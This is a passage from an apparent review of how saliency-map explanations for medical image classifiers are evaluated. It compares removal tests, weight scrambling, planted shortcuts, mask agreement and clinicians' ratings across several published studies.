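Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each hole with values that are hard to tell from the surrounding image. The software estimates a missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours have brightnesses of 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and the diagonal ones are all 0.4, the estimate is 2.2/6 + 1.6/12 = 0.5. Where several adjacent pixels are missing, the software solves their equations together. It then adds a little random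 noise so a network can't learn to recognise the filled pixels by their smoothness.

ROAD was tested with eight saliency methods. When removed pixels were filled with a constant value, removing the most important pixels first ranked the methods in an order unrelated to the one produced by removing the least important first (a rank correlation of −0.01 with retraining). One version of SmoothGrad came last among four methods when the most important pixels were removed first, but top when the least important were. With ROAD's fill, the correlation rose to 0.61.

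Retraining also made much less difference with ROAD. When pixels were removed from most to least important, the correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. In the reverse order, it rose from 0.09 to 0.94. Rong and colleagues concluded that researchers could skip retraining, which cut the time to test one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. For a hospital, the main benefit is that ROAD tests the original classifier rather than a retrained one.

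Even with a correlation of 0.61, the two orders differ considerably. Rong and colleagues suggest that some of the difference may be legitimate, since one method may be better at finding important pixels and another at finding irrelevant ones.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAD, like ROAR, has a persistent bias linked to how blurry a map is, which matters for any comparison of pixel-level with region-based maps. An earlier experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) fits this. Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps did slightly better under ROAR than the paper's own finer-grained method, but the difference disappeared when the researchers smoothed their own method's maps.

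One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. If the test follows a speckled map and removes every third pixel of a lung opacity, a network can recover most of the opacity from the pixels in between, and ROAD's fill will partly rebuild it. If the test follows a smooth map and removes the whole opacity, none of its pixels are left to rebuild it from. A region-based map could therefore beat a pixel-level map in a removal test because its pixels are grouped together, even if both maps come from the same scores.

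Transformers allow a different solution. A transformer works out how much each patch of the image should draw on the others, a calculation called attention, and the software can simply exclude a patch from it. This attention masking leaves no hole to fill. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared it with three fills in a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They tested several saliency methods on 116 scans, removing patches in steps of 5%. These are the deletion scores for a random order and three of the methods, where lower is better:

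| Order of removal | Black fill | White fill | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the attention values from successive layers. With black fill, both score almost the same as a random order. A network that divided its confidence evenly among three classes would score 0.333, so the figures suggest that confidence collapsed almost as soon as any black patches appeared. This is unsurprising because the black value was far below any value in the scans. With attention masking, a random order does much worse than all three methods.

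Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill, but their table supports a weaker claim, because Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout take the top two places in all four columns and differ by at most 0.010. The fill had a much larger effect on whether the test could distinguish a good map from a random one. The classifier was only 57% accurate, and attention masking cannot be used with the convolutional networks in many medical products.

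### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) introduced another test, which leaves the image intact and destroys what the network has learned. The software makes a heatmap with the trained network, replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and makes a second heatmap of the same X-ray. The scrambled network can no longer recognise pneumonia, so if the two heatmaps look alike, the first can't have depended much on what the network had learned. In a variant, researchers train a second network on shuffled labels, so that it has nothing medically meaningful to learn, and compare its heatmaps with those of the properly trained network.

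In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues summarise the results as showing that several widely used methods produced visually similar maps after the scrambling or shuffling. They link this finding in particular to Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network.

A map can look much the same without the network because the image itself has a lot of structure. One of the controls Hooker and colleagues used was an edge detector, a fixed formula from the 1960s that highlights sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Under ROAR, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than this formula. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would trace the ribs, the heart and the border of a dense opacity, and a radiologist might well find the result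 anatomically convincing.

Scrambling the network's weights can expose a bad method, but passing this test doesn't show that a method is good. A program that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would pass, because its map would change completely after scrambling.

For region-based maps such as XRAI's, the test should compare the rankings of the segments rather than their outlines. XRAI draws the outlines from the image alone, so scrambling the model does not change them.

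### Planting a shortcut

All these tests are attempts to infer what the network used. Researchers can also choose this in advance by adding a feature to the images that reveals the label and training a network to depend on it.

For the pneumonia classifier, experimenters might add a small white square to the corner of every training film that shows pneumonia, and to no others. Before testing any heatmap, they have to confirm that the trained network relies on the square. It does if adding the square to a healthy film raises the pneumonia score from, say, 0.10 to 0.93, and removing it from a pneumonia film lowers the score about as much. A faithful heatmap should then highlight the square, and the experimenters can measure the share of the heat that falls inside it. Mask agreement uses the same calculation with a radiologist's outline, which marks what the network should have used rather than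 what it did use.

The experiment also needs a control network, trained on films in which the squares appear at random and predict nothing. Heatmaps may highlight bright objects with sharp edges even when the network doesn't use them. If the heatmap puts 40% of its heat in the square for the first network and 35% for the control, most of that heat is a response to how the square looks. Reporting only the 40% would make the method look much better at detecting shortcuts than it is.

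Hooker and colleagues applied the same idea on a small scale with a data set of 16 numbers, four of which they knew to be informative. Brocki and colleagues' CT task comes close to it in a medical setting. They deliberately chose an easy problem, in which experts could point to where contrast agent shows up, and their network classified 99.4% of the test slices correctly. But the network could have relied on other parts of the image, so Brocki and colleagues call the expert outlines only a proxy for the truth.

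A method that reveals a planted square will not necessarily reveal every other shortcut. Real shortcuts can be spread across the whole film, such as the overall brightness or grain that one hospital's equipment produces. A heatmap shows where the important pixels are, so if they are everywhere, even a perfectly faithful map might show no recognizable pattern. A network may also use the square and the lungs together, in which case a map that highlights both is correct. Only an experiment with doctors can establish whether seeing the highlighted square would make them distrust the classifier.

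### How far the tests agree

Researchers have several tests to choose from. In a paper for a workshop at the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, Kowsar and colleagues examined whether these tests favour the same maps. They applied 11 saliency methods to three models: a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a vision transformer, and a vision-language model (CLIP). The images came from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and from ten MedMNIST datasets of low-resolution medical images such as CT slices, retinal scans and microscope slides.

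They scored every map on insertion, deletion and four other measures. One is infidelity, which adds small random changes e to the image x and checks whether the saliency scores g predict the change in the network's output f:

Infidelity = average of (e · g − [f(x) − f(x − e)])²

If a pixel has a score of 0.5 and the software darkens it by 0.2, the predicted drop in the output is 0.1. If the output drops by 0.3 instead, the squared error is 0.04. Another measure, sensitivity, is the largest change in the map after a tiny change to the image, and lower values are better. This kind of stability is desirable, but it doesn't show that the map is faithful to the network, because a map that was identical for every patient would get a perfect score. The last two measures, PIC and AIC, start from a blurred image, restore the areas that the map ranks highest, and track the network's confidence and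 accuracy.

Kowsar and colleagues found that no method was best in every case. By average rank over the six measures, SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on the vision transformer and occlusion on CLIP. Methods with low infidelity did not reliably have low sensitivity. They recommend choosing a method according to the network and the type of image.

The figures in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* do not support recommendations that specific. In the supplementary tables, the metrics PIC and AIC have identical values in every row for ResNet-50, so the average rank counts one measurement twice. The averages in the main paper also don't match the supplement. For example, the main paper gives SmoothGrad an average rank of 2.33 on eye images, but the supplement gives 2.00 on one of the two eye datasets and 6.17 on the other, which average about 4.1. Across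 all ten medical datasets, the supplement's average ranks for ResNet-50 range only from 5.4 for plain gradients to 6.8 for Grad-CAM. If the methods were ranked at random on each dataset, each would average about 6.

For two of the ten datasets, the ResNet-50 classifier put every test image in the same class. The study also left out both chest X-ray datasets because the classifiers' predictions were unstable or degenerate, and it scored only images that the networks had classified correctly. It therefore has no results for the pneumonia case or for maps of misclassified images.

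The disagreement between individual measures is easier to trust because it doesn't depend on the averaging. Insertion and deletion scores are both supposed to measure faithfulness, and both use the same ranking of pixels. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of the 11 methods (0.630) but the worst deletion score (0.165). On breast ultrasound, it had the worst insertion score and the best deletion score. Ranking all 11 methods by their published scores gives a correlation between insertion and deletion of −0.15 on ImageNet, −0.52 on breast ultrasound and 0.37 on one of the CT datasets.

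One possible cause is that the ultrasound scores depended heavily on how the network happened to respond to blank images. For most methods, its average confidence stayed around 0.8 or 0.9 while the software deleted the supposedly most important pixels, and it was about as high while the software restored them. The network was probably confident even when most of the image was blank.

*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) tested seven metrics for judging saliency maps. It applied them to eight saliency methods on large collections of brain MRI scans and compared the results with measurements of brain anatomy and radiologists' assessments. Many widely used metrics had a negligible correlation with this clinical evidence, and they often depended more on the network's design than on the quality of the explanation. Only robustness did well throughout.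 It measures how similar the maps remain when the network is retrained from different random starting points.

Agreement with clinical evidence is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness. If a network relied on a shortcut, a faithful map should agree poorly with brain anatomy. An edge detector would also score perfectly on the robustness metric, because it draws the same map for every network. Anyone who uses that metric should therefore scramble the network's weights as well. A good method should produce similar maps for two networks that have learned the same task, and a different map for a network that has learned nothing.

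Results from one setting are a poor guide to another. *XIME3D* (2026), which covers more than 300 experimental configurations in 3D medical imaging, found that Integrated Gradients and a variant of it gave the explanations most consistent with the model, while SmoothGrad and VarGrad were less sensitive to the model's behaviour. But VarGrad did far better than Integrated Gradients under ROAR, and SmoothGrad had the higher fidelity on Brocki and colleagues' CT slices. These studies used different images, networks and tests, so they don't strictly contradict each other. To find out whether a heatmap reflects a particular pneumonia classifier, a developer will have to test it on that classifier, compare the results with a random ranking, and try more than one way of replacing the removed pixels.

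## Studies that apply both kinds of metric to the same maps

If mask agreement and faithfulness ranked saliency methods in the same order, a developer could run whichever test was easier. Checking whether they do requires both kinds of score for the same maps, because separate studies use different images, networks and methods.

### Contrast agent in CT slices

Brocki and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained a ResNet-50 to classify single chest CT slices by whether the patient had received contrast agent. The training set had 2,074 slices from 1,037 patients, and the test set had 4,144 slices from 259 patients. On 290 slices, they outlined the areas that a clinical expert would check for contrast agent, which covered 3.6% of a slice on average.

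They tested seven saliency methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients with both a black and a white baseline, Expected Gradients, and Deconvolution. Expected Gradients replaces the fixed baseline with randomly chosen training images, and Deconvolution runs a mirror version of the network backwards to the pixels.

Each method received scores for fidelity, pixel-level ROC area and Dice, of which only the last two use the expert outlines. To calculate Dice, the software first averaged the pixel scores within segments, as XRAI does, and then compared the highest-ranked segments with the outlines. The published Dice score is the highest that each method reached at any cut-off, which was always with 5% to 10% of the image shown.

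| Method | Fidelity | Pixel-level ROC area | Highest Dice, after averaging by region |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients, black and white | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Plain gradients | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Deconvolution | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients, black | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
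| Random scores | 0.00 | about 0.50 | 0.09 |

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline came last on fidelity but second on Dice. Brocki and colleagues call this the most glaring difference between the metrics and conclude that "model-centric" and "human-centric" evaluation have a critical discrepancy. They suggest that the network may need only a few pixels. If so, the other pixels would be ranked more or less randomly and would match the outlines poorly.

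The fidelity scores are also flawed. Accuracy is averaged over the two classes, so a network with no information would score 50%. If masking only removed information, accuracy could not fall below that level, and the area between the curves could not exceed about 0.5. Four methods scored more than 0.5, so accuracy must have dropped below chance. The fill probably caused this. Its colour depended on the label, which seems to have pushed the network towards the wrong answer, so fidelity partly measures how quickly each method's ranking spread misleading pixels over the important areas.

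The results in the table also use only the size of each score, not its sign. When Brocki and colleagues kept the signs, the fidelity of both versions of Integrated Gradients fell to 0.00, no better than random. The most negative pixels now ranked as the least important, but masking them quickly reduced accuracy. Those pixels had apparently supported the correct answer, although a negative score is supposed to mean evidence against it. A heatmap that displayed only the positive scores would not have highlighted these pixels for a doctor.

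### How closely the three metrics agree

If the metrics differed mainly in whether they compare an explanation with the model or with human expectations, the two mask metrics should agree with each other and differ from fidelity. Rank correlations computed from the published scores can test this.

| Pair of metrics | Signs ignored | Signs kept | Signs ignored, without black-baseline Integrated Gradients |
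|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity and ROC area | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| ROC area and Dice | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Fidelity and Dice | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

When signs are ignored, ROC area agrees with fidelity (0.68) at least as well as it does with Dice (0.62), even though ROC area and Dice both use the expert outlines. When signs are kept, ROC area and Dice each agree more with fidelity than with each other. Dividing the metrics into human-centric and model-centric does not predict this pattern.

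Another possible explanation for the different rankings is that fidelity and ROC area use individual pixel scores, while Dice uses averages over segments. Averaging can change a method's rank considerably. If Integrated Gradients produces noisy scores that are roughly right on average within each segment, it will do badly when the software removes single pixels and well when it ranks whole segments. Averaging can also lose information. Expected Gradients had a Dice score of 0.55 with signs kept and 0.42 without them, and Brocki and colleagues think that some of the information cancelled out when scores were averaged over segments drawn from the image, which need not follow the clusters of high scores on the map.

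The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because it didn't include a fourth score that measures fidelity by removing regions. If that score ranked the methods as Dice did, the form of the map would be the better explanation. The original reading would look stronger if the ranking matched the one from pixel-based fidelity instead.

None of these correlations supports a general claim. With only seven methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and some of the seven are close variants. The correlations also depend heavily on which methods are included (last column of the table). Leaving out a single method raises the correlation between fidelity and Dice from 0.13 to 0.58. The study also covers only one easy task and one network, as Brocki and colleagues acknowledge.

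### Eight methods on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared mask agreement with the scrambling test. They used two public collections of chest X-rays, one with outlines of pneumothorax and the other with boxes around pneumonia. The test sets had 1,068 and 1,486 films. Eight saliency methods explained the predictions of a network design called InceptionV3, and the team put the maps through four tests:

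1. Localisation. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the fraction of marked pixels that lie inside the expert's area, and recall is the fraction of that area that the software marks. Unlike ROC area, this score doesn't rise because much of the film is empty.
2. Weight scrambling. The software scrambled the network layer by layer and compared the new map with the original by structural similarity, an index that is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common. To pass, the two maps had to be less alike than the maps of two different patients typically are.
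3. Repeatability, which is the similarity between maps from two separately trained copies of the same network design.
4. Reproducibility, which is the similarity between maps from two different designs. In this test and in the repeatability test, a method passed if the similarity exceeded 0.5.

The baseline for localisation was a fixed map made by averaging all the areas marked by experts in the training and validation films. The table shows which methods passed on each of the two collections.

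| Method | Locates better than the average mask | Changes when the weights are scrambled | Similar map from a retrained network | Similar map from another design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated Gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
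| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Guided Backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |

XRAI was the only method that beat the average mask. On pneumothorax, it scored 0.224, against 0.142 for the average mask and 0.404 for a U-Net, a network trained to draw outlines. On pneumonia, it scored 0.519, against 0.465 for the average mask and 0.596 for RetinaNet, a network trained to draw boxes. Arun and colleagues therefore recommend such networks when the user wants to know where an abnormality is.

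XRAI also failed the scrambling test on both collections, which the researchers interpret as evidence that its maps don't vary with what the network has learned. On this reading, XRAI's maps matched the experts' masks best but were among the least faithful, so a hospital that chose a method by mask agreement would have made a poor choice.

XRAI's failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the structural comparison is biased towards failing it. Scrambling doesn't move XRAI's segment borders, so the maps before and after share them even if the ranking of the segments changes, whereas maps of two different patients don't. The shared borders probably also raise XRAI's similarity in the repeatability test, where it scored highest on both collections (0.643 and 0.836).

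Another result from the same study suggests that XRAI does depend on the network. Its maps located both diseases significantly better when they came from the trained network than from a random one. SmoothGrad did not pass this check. For pneumonia, its maps from a random network matched the experts' boxes better than those from the trained network.

Some of the results also depend on the dataset. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad all failed the scrambling test on pneumothorax but passed it on pneumonia. Guided Backpropagation, which Kowsar and colleagues single out for producing similar maps after scrambling, passed on both. A result on this test is specific to the method, network, dataset, and index used.

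Arun and colleagues also give an example of evidence outside the expert outline. A chest tube suggests a pneumothorax, since doctors insert tubes to treat one, but much of the tube may lie elsewhere on the X-ray. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (2024) applied four similar criteria to X-rays of the arm and shoulder and concluded that the maps were not trustworthy explanations.

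### Sixteen methods on brain tumours

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, evaluated maps with a removal test, expert outlines, artificial tumours and ratings by doctors. Of the 102 papers on explanations for medical images in their review, only 5% evaluated the maps with both computed metrics and physicians.

Their network graded gliomas, a kind of brain tumour, as lower or high grade, and was right for 87.8% of patients. It received four MRI scans of each brain, each showing tissue differently: T1, T1C (T1 with contrast agent), T2 and FLAIR. One neurosurgeon reported spending 90% of the reading time on T1C. A heatmap that marks the tumour on the wrong scan would therefore seem odd to a surgeon even if its position were perfect.

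Jin and colleagues built this into a score, modality-specific feature importance (MSFI). For each scan m, the software computes the share of the heat that lies inside the tumour outline and weights it by the scan's importance, φₘ:

MSFI = Σ φₘ × (heat inside the outline on scan m ÷ all heat on scan m) ÷ Σ φₘ

The weight of scan m, φₘ, is the average change in the network's accuracy that the scan accounts for when the software erases the tumour area from different combinations of scans. If T1C has a weight of 0.8 and FLAIR 0.2, a map with 60% of its T1C heat and 10% of its FLAIR heat inside the tumour scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. With the percentages swapped, it would score 0.20. Jin and colleagues use MSFI to measure plausibility, but it is a hybrid because it combines an expert's outline with weights derived from the model.

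For faithfulness they used a removal test. Its ablation score is the area under the accuracy curve for a random order of removal minus the area for the map's order, so zero means no better than random. These are the results for six of the 16 methods:

| Method | Ablation score | Share of heat in tumour | MSFI | MSFI on artificial tumours | Doctors' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
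| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.7 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.6 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.0 |

LIME alters parts of the image at random and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. Shapley Value Sampling averages the effect of adding each part to many combinations of the others. Both resemble the ablation test, which may be why they did so well on it.

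Across all 16 methods, the ablation score has a rank correlation of 0.16 with the share of heat in the tumour and 0.10 with IoU. The two mask metrics, heat share and IoU, correlate with each other at 0.48. These results fit the division between model and human expectations better than Brocki and colleagues' own figures do.

Jin and colleagues generated artificial brain scans so that they would know what the network relied on. They made lower-grade tumours round and high-grade tumours irregular. The shape always matched the label on the T1C scan, but only 70% of the time on the FLAIR scan. They then tested the trained network on images in which only one of the two scans showed the correct shape. The network was right 99% of the time when that scan was T1C and never when it was FLAIR. It had evidently learned to rely on T1C, so a faithful map should highlight the tumour on that scan. No explanation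 method averaged more than 0.5 when tested for this.

The artificial-tumour score and the ablation score are both meant to measure faithfulness, but their rank correlation across methods is −0.01. The artificial-tumour score has a rank correlation of 0.82 with a mask metric, the share of heat inside the tumour on real scans. This may be because those two scores use almost the same formula, so a method that spreads its heat widely will do badly on both, whatever the network relies on. Or the network that graded real scans may also have relied on the tumour. In that case, the heat share would be a reasonable guide to faithfulness, and the ablation score, which depends on altered scans, would be unreliable.

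On real scans, nobody knows how far the network depends on the tumour. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) reports that in one widely used brain tumour dataset, the type of tumour can be predicted from parts of the image outside it. The paper warns that rewarding a network during training for heatmaps that fall on the lesion can raise mask agreement without proving that the lesion's pixels influence the output most. Faithfulness scores can also be manipulated. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, describes a deliberately wrong map, Fake-CAM, that outscored the best existing methods on standard metrics.

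Jin and colleagues repeated the glioma experiment with five networks in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*. The correlation between the 16 methods' rankings by ablation score and by median MSFI on correctly graded scans is 0.01. This is close to zero, like the earlier figure of 0.16, but the two studies aren't independent evidence because they used the same collection of scans. The ablation scores were also unstable. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.21 in the first study and 0.53 in the second, with the same kind of network.

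The guidelines paper also tested 12 of the methods on knee MRI, with a network that detects tears in the meniscus, a pad of cartilage. Their ablation scores all lay between −0.05 and 0.00, so none identified important areas better than a random map. The methods' ranking for gliomas did not hold for knees either, so good results on brain tumours would not have helped a developer choose a method for knee scans.

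### The doctors' ratings

In the first study, six neurosurgeons rated how closely each heatmap matched their clinical judgment. They agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In the guidelines study, alpha was 0.528, still below the 0.667 that Jin and colleagues cite as the minimum.

The average ratings in the first study correlated moderately with MSFI and with the share of heat in the tumour (0.43 for both) and weakly with IoU (0.26). The ratings' rank correlation with the ablation score was −0.08. SmoothGrad had the highest rating (0.7), although only 16% of its heat lay in the tumour. LIME had the best ablation score and a rating of 0.1.

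The survey showed maps for only two patients, one whose tumour the network had graded correctly and one whose tumour it had misgraded, so the ratings are weak evidence about any single method. They do suggest that mask agreement is an imperfect substitute even for plausibility, the property it is supposed to measure. The surgeons also agreed too little with one another for one surgeon's opinion of a heatmap to predict another's well.

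### Whether the map looks worse when the model is wrong

A heatmap could still be valuable if it helped doctors notice the AI's errors. In the guidelines paper, Jin and colleagues call this criterion informative plausibility. A map should look plausible when the AI is right and implausible when it is wrong. They consider the criterion meaningful only for maps that are faithful to the model.

The test compares the plausibility scores of correct and incorrect predictions. For gliomas, six of the 16 methods had significantly higher MSFI scores when the network was right. Occlusion showed the largest difference, with a median of 0.55 for correct predictions and 0.24 for incorrect ones.

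Part of this difference came from tumour grade, because with every method high-grade gliomas had higher MSFI scores than lower-grade ones, whether or not the network was right. When Jin and colleagues looked only at scans that the network had classified as high grade, Occlusion (p = 0.003) and Feature Ablation (p = 0.01), which erases one segment of the image at a time, were the only methods that still showed a significant difference. No method showed a significant difference for scans classified as lower grade. These p-values are probably too low, because the analysis pooled the results of five similar networks on the same patients and treated them as separate observations. On the knee scans, no method showed a difference.

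A heatmap can be a poor warning of error even if the median scores for right and wrong predictions differ significantly. For Occlusion and Feature Ablation, the two sets of scores largely overlapped. Suppose the pneumonia classifier is wrong on 10 of 100 films, and its heatmap looks implausible on five of these and on 18 of the 90 films it gets right. If the doctor rejected the classifier's answer whenever the map looked implausible, she would discard 18 correct answers to avoid five errors.

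On the glioma scans, heatmaps did better at reflecting the network's confidence, though the doctor can read the predicted probability directly from the output. MSFI rose with that probability for all 16 methods, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.60. On the knee scans, the correlations were slightly negative.

*CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* (2026) reports a similar result. It computed heat share, deletion, insertion and weight scrambling for the maps of 47 patients. Heat share, the share of a map's heat that falls inside the lesion, correlated at 0.405 with the accuracy of the network's outline of that lesion. Lesion size may account for some of this correlation, since a large lesion tends to capture more heat and is easier to outline. The paper warns that its measures are not evidence that the maps identify clinically meaningful structures.

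Saliency maps can fail to warn that a model is performing worse. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays so that a commercial prototype's area under the ROC curve dropped by 8.6% while its saliency maps, and therefore any mask score, stayed the same. Experts who tried to identify the altered X-rays were right less than 44.8% of the time, so inspecting the images was no safeguard either. Ordinary errors may affect the maps differently from these deliberate alterations.

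When the test measures decision quality by correctness, it also penalises a faithful map that shows the model used a shortcut to reach a correct answer. Jin and colleagues do allow tests against other measures, such as known biases, and a planted shortcut would be a suitable one.

### Four criteria in a fixed order

In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) arrange the tests in order: consistency (similar maps for slightly altered images), plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. A method has to pass the first three before clinicians spend time on it. The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, but their framework sets no pass marks.

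They tried the first three criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because software had generated the images, they knew exactly where each lesion was and did not need an expert to outline it. They used a neural network to detect the lesions and two methods to explain its output. Ablation CAM removes parts of the network one at a time and records the effect, while Eigen CAM extracts the main pattern in the network's feature maps.

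The consistency test varied the X-ray dose and rotated the images. The maps fluctuated noticeably even though the network's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM did better than Eigen CAM on both plausibility and fidelity, so the two kinds of metric agreed. But with only two methods to rank, they would have agreed half the time by chance.

Lago and colleagues' interpretation of fidelity is also debatable. In one example, they erased the part of the image where the heatmap was hottest and ran the network again. The prediction stayed the same but the heatmap changed a great deal, which they took as a sign of higher fidelity. Under the usual deletion test, an unchanged prediction would be evidence of lower fidelity.

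Lago and colleagues test plausibility before fidelity, whereas Jin and colleagues insist on testing fidelity, which they call truthfulness, first. If a method must pass both tests, the order changes how much work the evaluation takes but not which methods pass. More importantly, they disagree about whether plausibility should be required at all. Lago and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the image background. A map that showed this would have high fidelity and low plausibility, so their sequence would rule it out before any clinician saw it. Under Jin and colleagues' guidelines, the same map would be acceptable because it exposes a flaw in the model.

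Lago and colleagues did not test usefulness, which they say is possible only in studies with medical professionals.

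## Why a good score on either metric need not help a decision

A saliency map can be faithful to the model, plausible to the doctor, both, or neither. In the running example, suppose the classifier based its 0.82 for pneumonia on either the opacity in the lower right lung or a hospital marker in the corner of the film.

| | Heatmap highlights the opacity (plausible) | Heatmap highlights the marker (implausible) |
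|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The classifier used the opacity, and the doctor can see that | The classifier used the marker, and the doctor can see the fault |
| Unfaithful | The classifier used the marker, but the map hides the fault | The classifier used the opacity, but the map makes a sound answer look absurd |

The doctor can see which column applies by looking at the heatmap, but she has no way to see which row.

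When the classifier relied on the marker, a faithful map highlights the marker and so fails the mask test. That failure is useful because it shows that the 0.82 is weak evidence about the lungs. The patient may still have pneumonia, so the doctor should read the film as if she had no AI. Choosing a saliency method by mask agreement discards this warning. Suppose the classifier relied on the opacity in 70 of 100 pneumonia films and on the marker in the other 30. A perfectly faithful method would have a hit rate of 70%, while a method that always highlighted the opacity would score 100% and hide all 30 faults.

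*AttributionLab* (2023) describes the mistake as confirmation bias, in which people conclude that a map is correct because it highlights the object they would have used themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about models that process text, argue for this reason that researchers should evaluate faithfulness and plausibility separately. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their guidelines exclude human judgments of an explanation, and labels supplied by people, from any test of faithfulness, which would rule out expert masks.

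They also exclude the user's performance as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a heatmap over a text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking maps, distrust the others and make better decisions, although the maps never reflected what the model did. The equivalent for X-rays would highlight the lung whenever the classifier was right and the corner of the film whenever it was wrong. So a map can in principle be useful without being faithful, and a successful trial with doctors would not establish that the heatmaps were faithful. The imagined design makes little practical sense, since software that could detect the classifier's errors could simply print a warning.

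### The case for maps that doctors can read

Jin and colleagues, who would test faithfulness before plausibility, describe two harms from skipping the faithfulness test. A doctor may reject a correct answer because the saliency method produced an unreasonable map (the bottom right cell of the table). And developers who select methods for plausibility alone may end up with maps that make wrong answers convincing. Jin and colleagues would use a plausibility score to check whether maps look worse when the AI is wrong (the informative plausibility of the previous section), not as a target for developers to maximise.

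Clinicians can't use a map they can't read, however faithful it is. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, give the extreme example of a list of all the network's parameters, which would be an entirely faithful explanation that no user could understand. Ordinary saliency maps can also be too hard to read. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, dropped plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a related method called SHAP from their experiment after a pilot because the maps were too noisy for people to use. Jin and colleagues' own guidelines require that doctors be able to understand an explanation without technical knowledge, and that it fit the way doctors reason, which is to find the relevant features in an image and then interpret them.

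This reply is correct, but it is an argument for readable maps rather than plausible ones. A map can be readable without matching a radiologist's outline. For example, a neat box around the hospital marker is easy to read but makes no medical sense. Developers can make a speckled map more readable by smoothing it or grouping its pixels into regions, provided they retest the result for faithfulness.

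A heatmap that is faithful, plausible and readable can still fail to help a doctor decide. The classifier may have used the right opacity but misclassified it, for example by labelling a partly collapsed lung as pneumonia. The heatmap then highlights the same area as it would for a correct answer, and may make the doctor more willing to accept the wrong one.

### Accepting and rejecting the AI's answer

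Whether a map helps depends on how it changes two rates: how often clinicians accept the AI's advice when it is right, and how often they reject it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is called under-reliance. If there are only two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong one leads to the right one, then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

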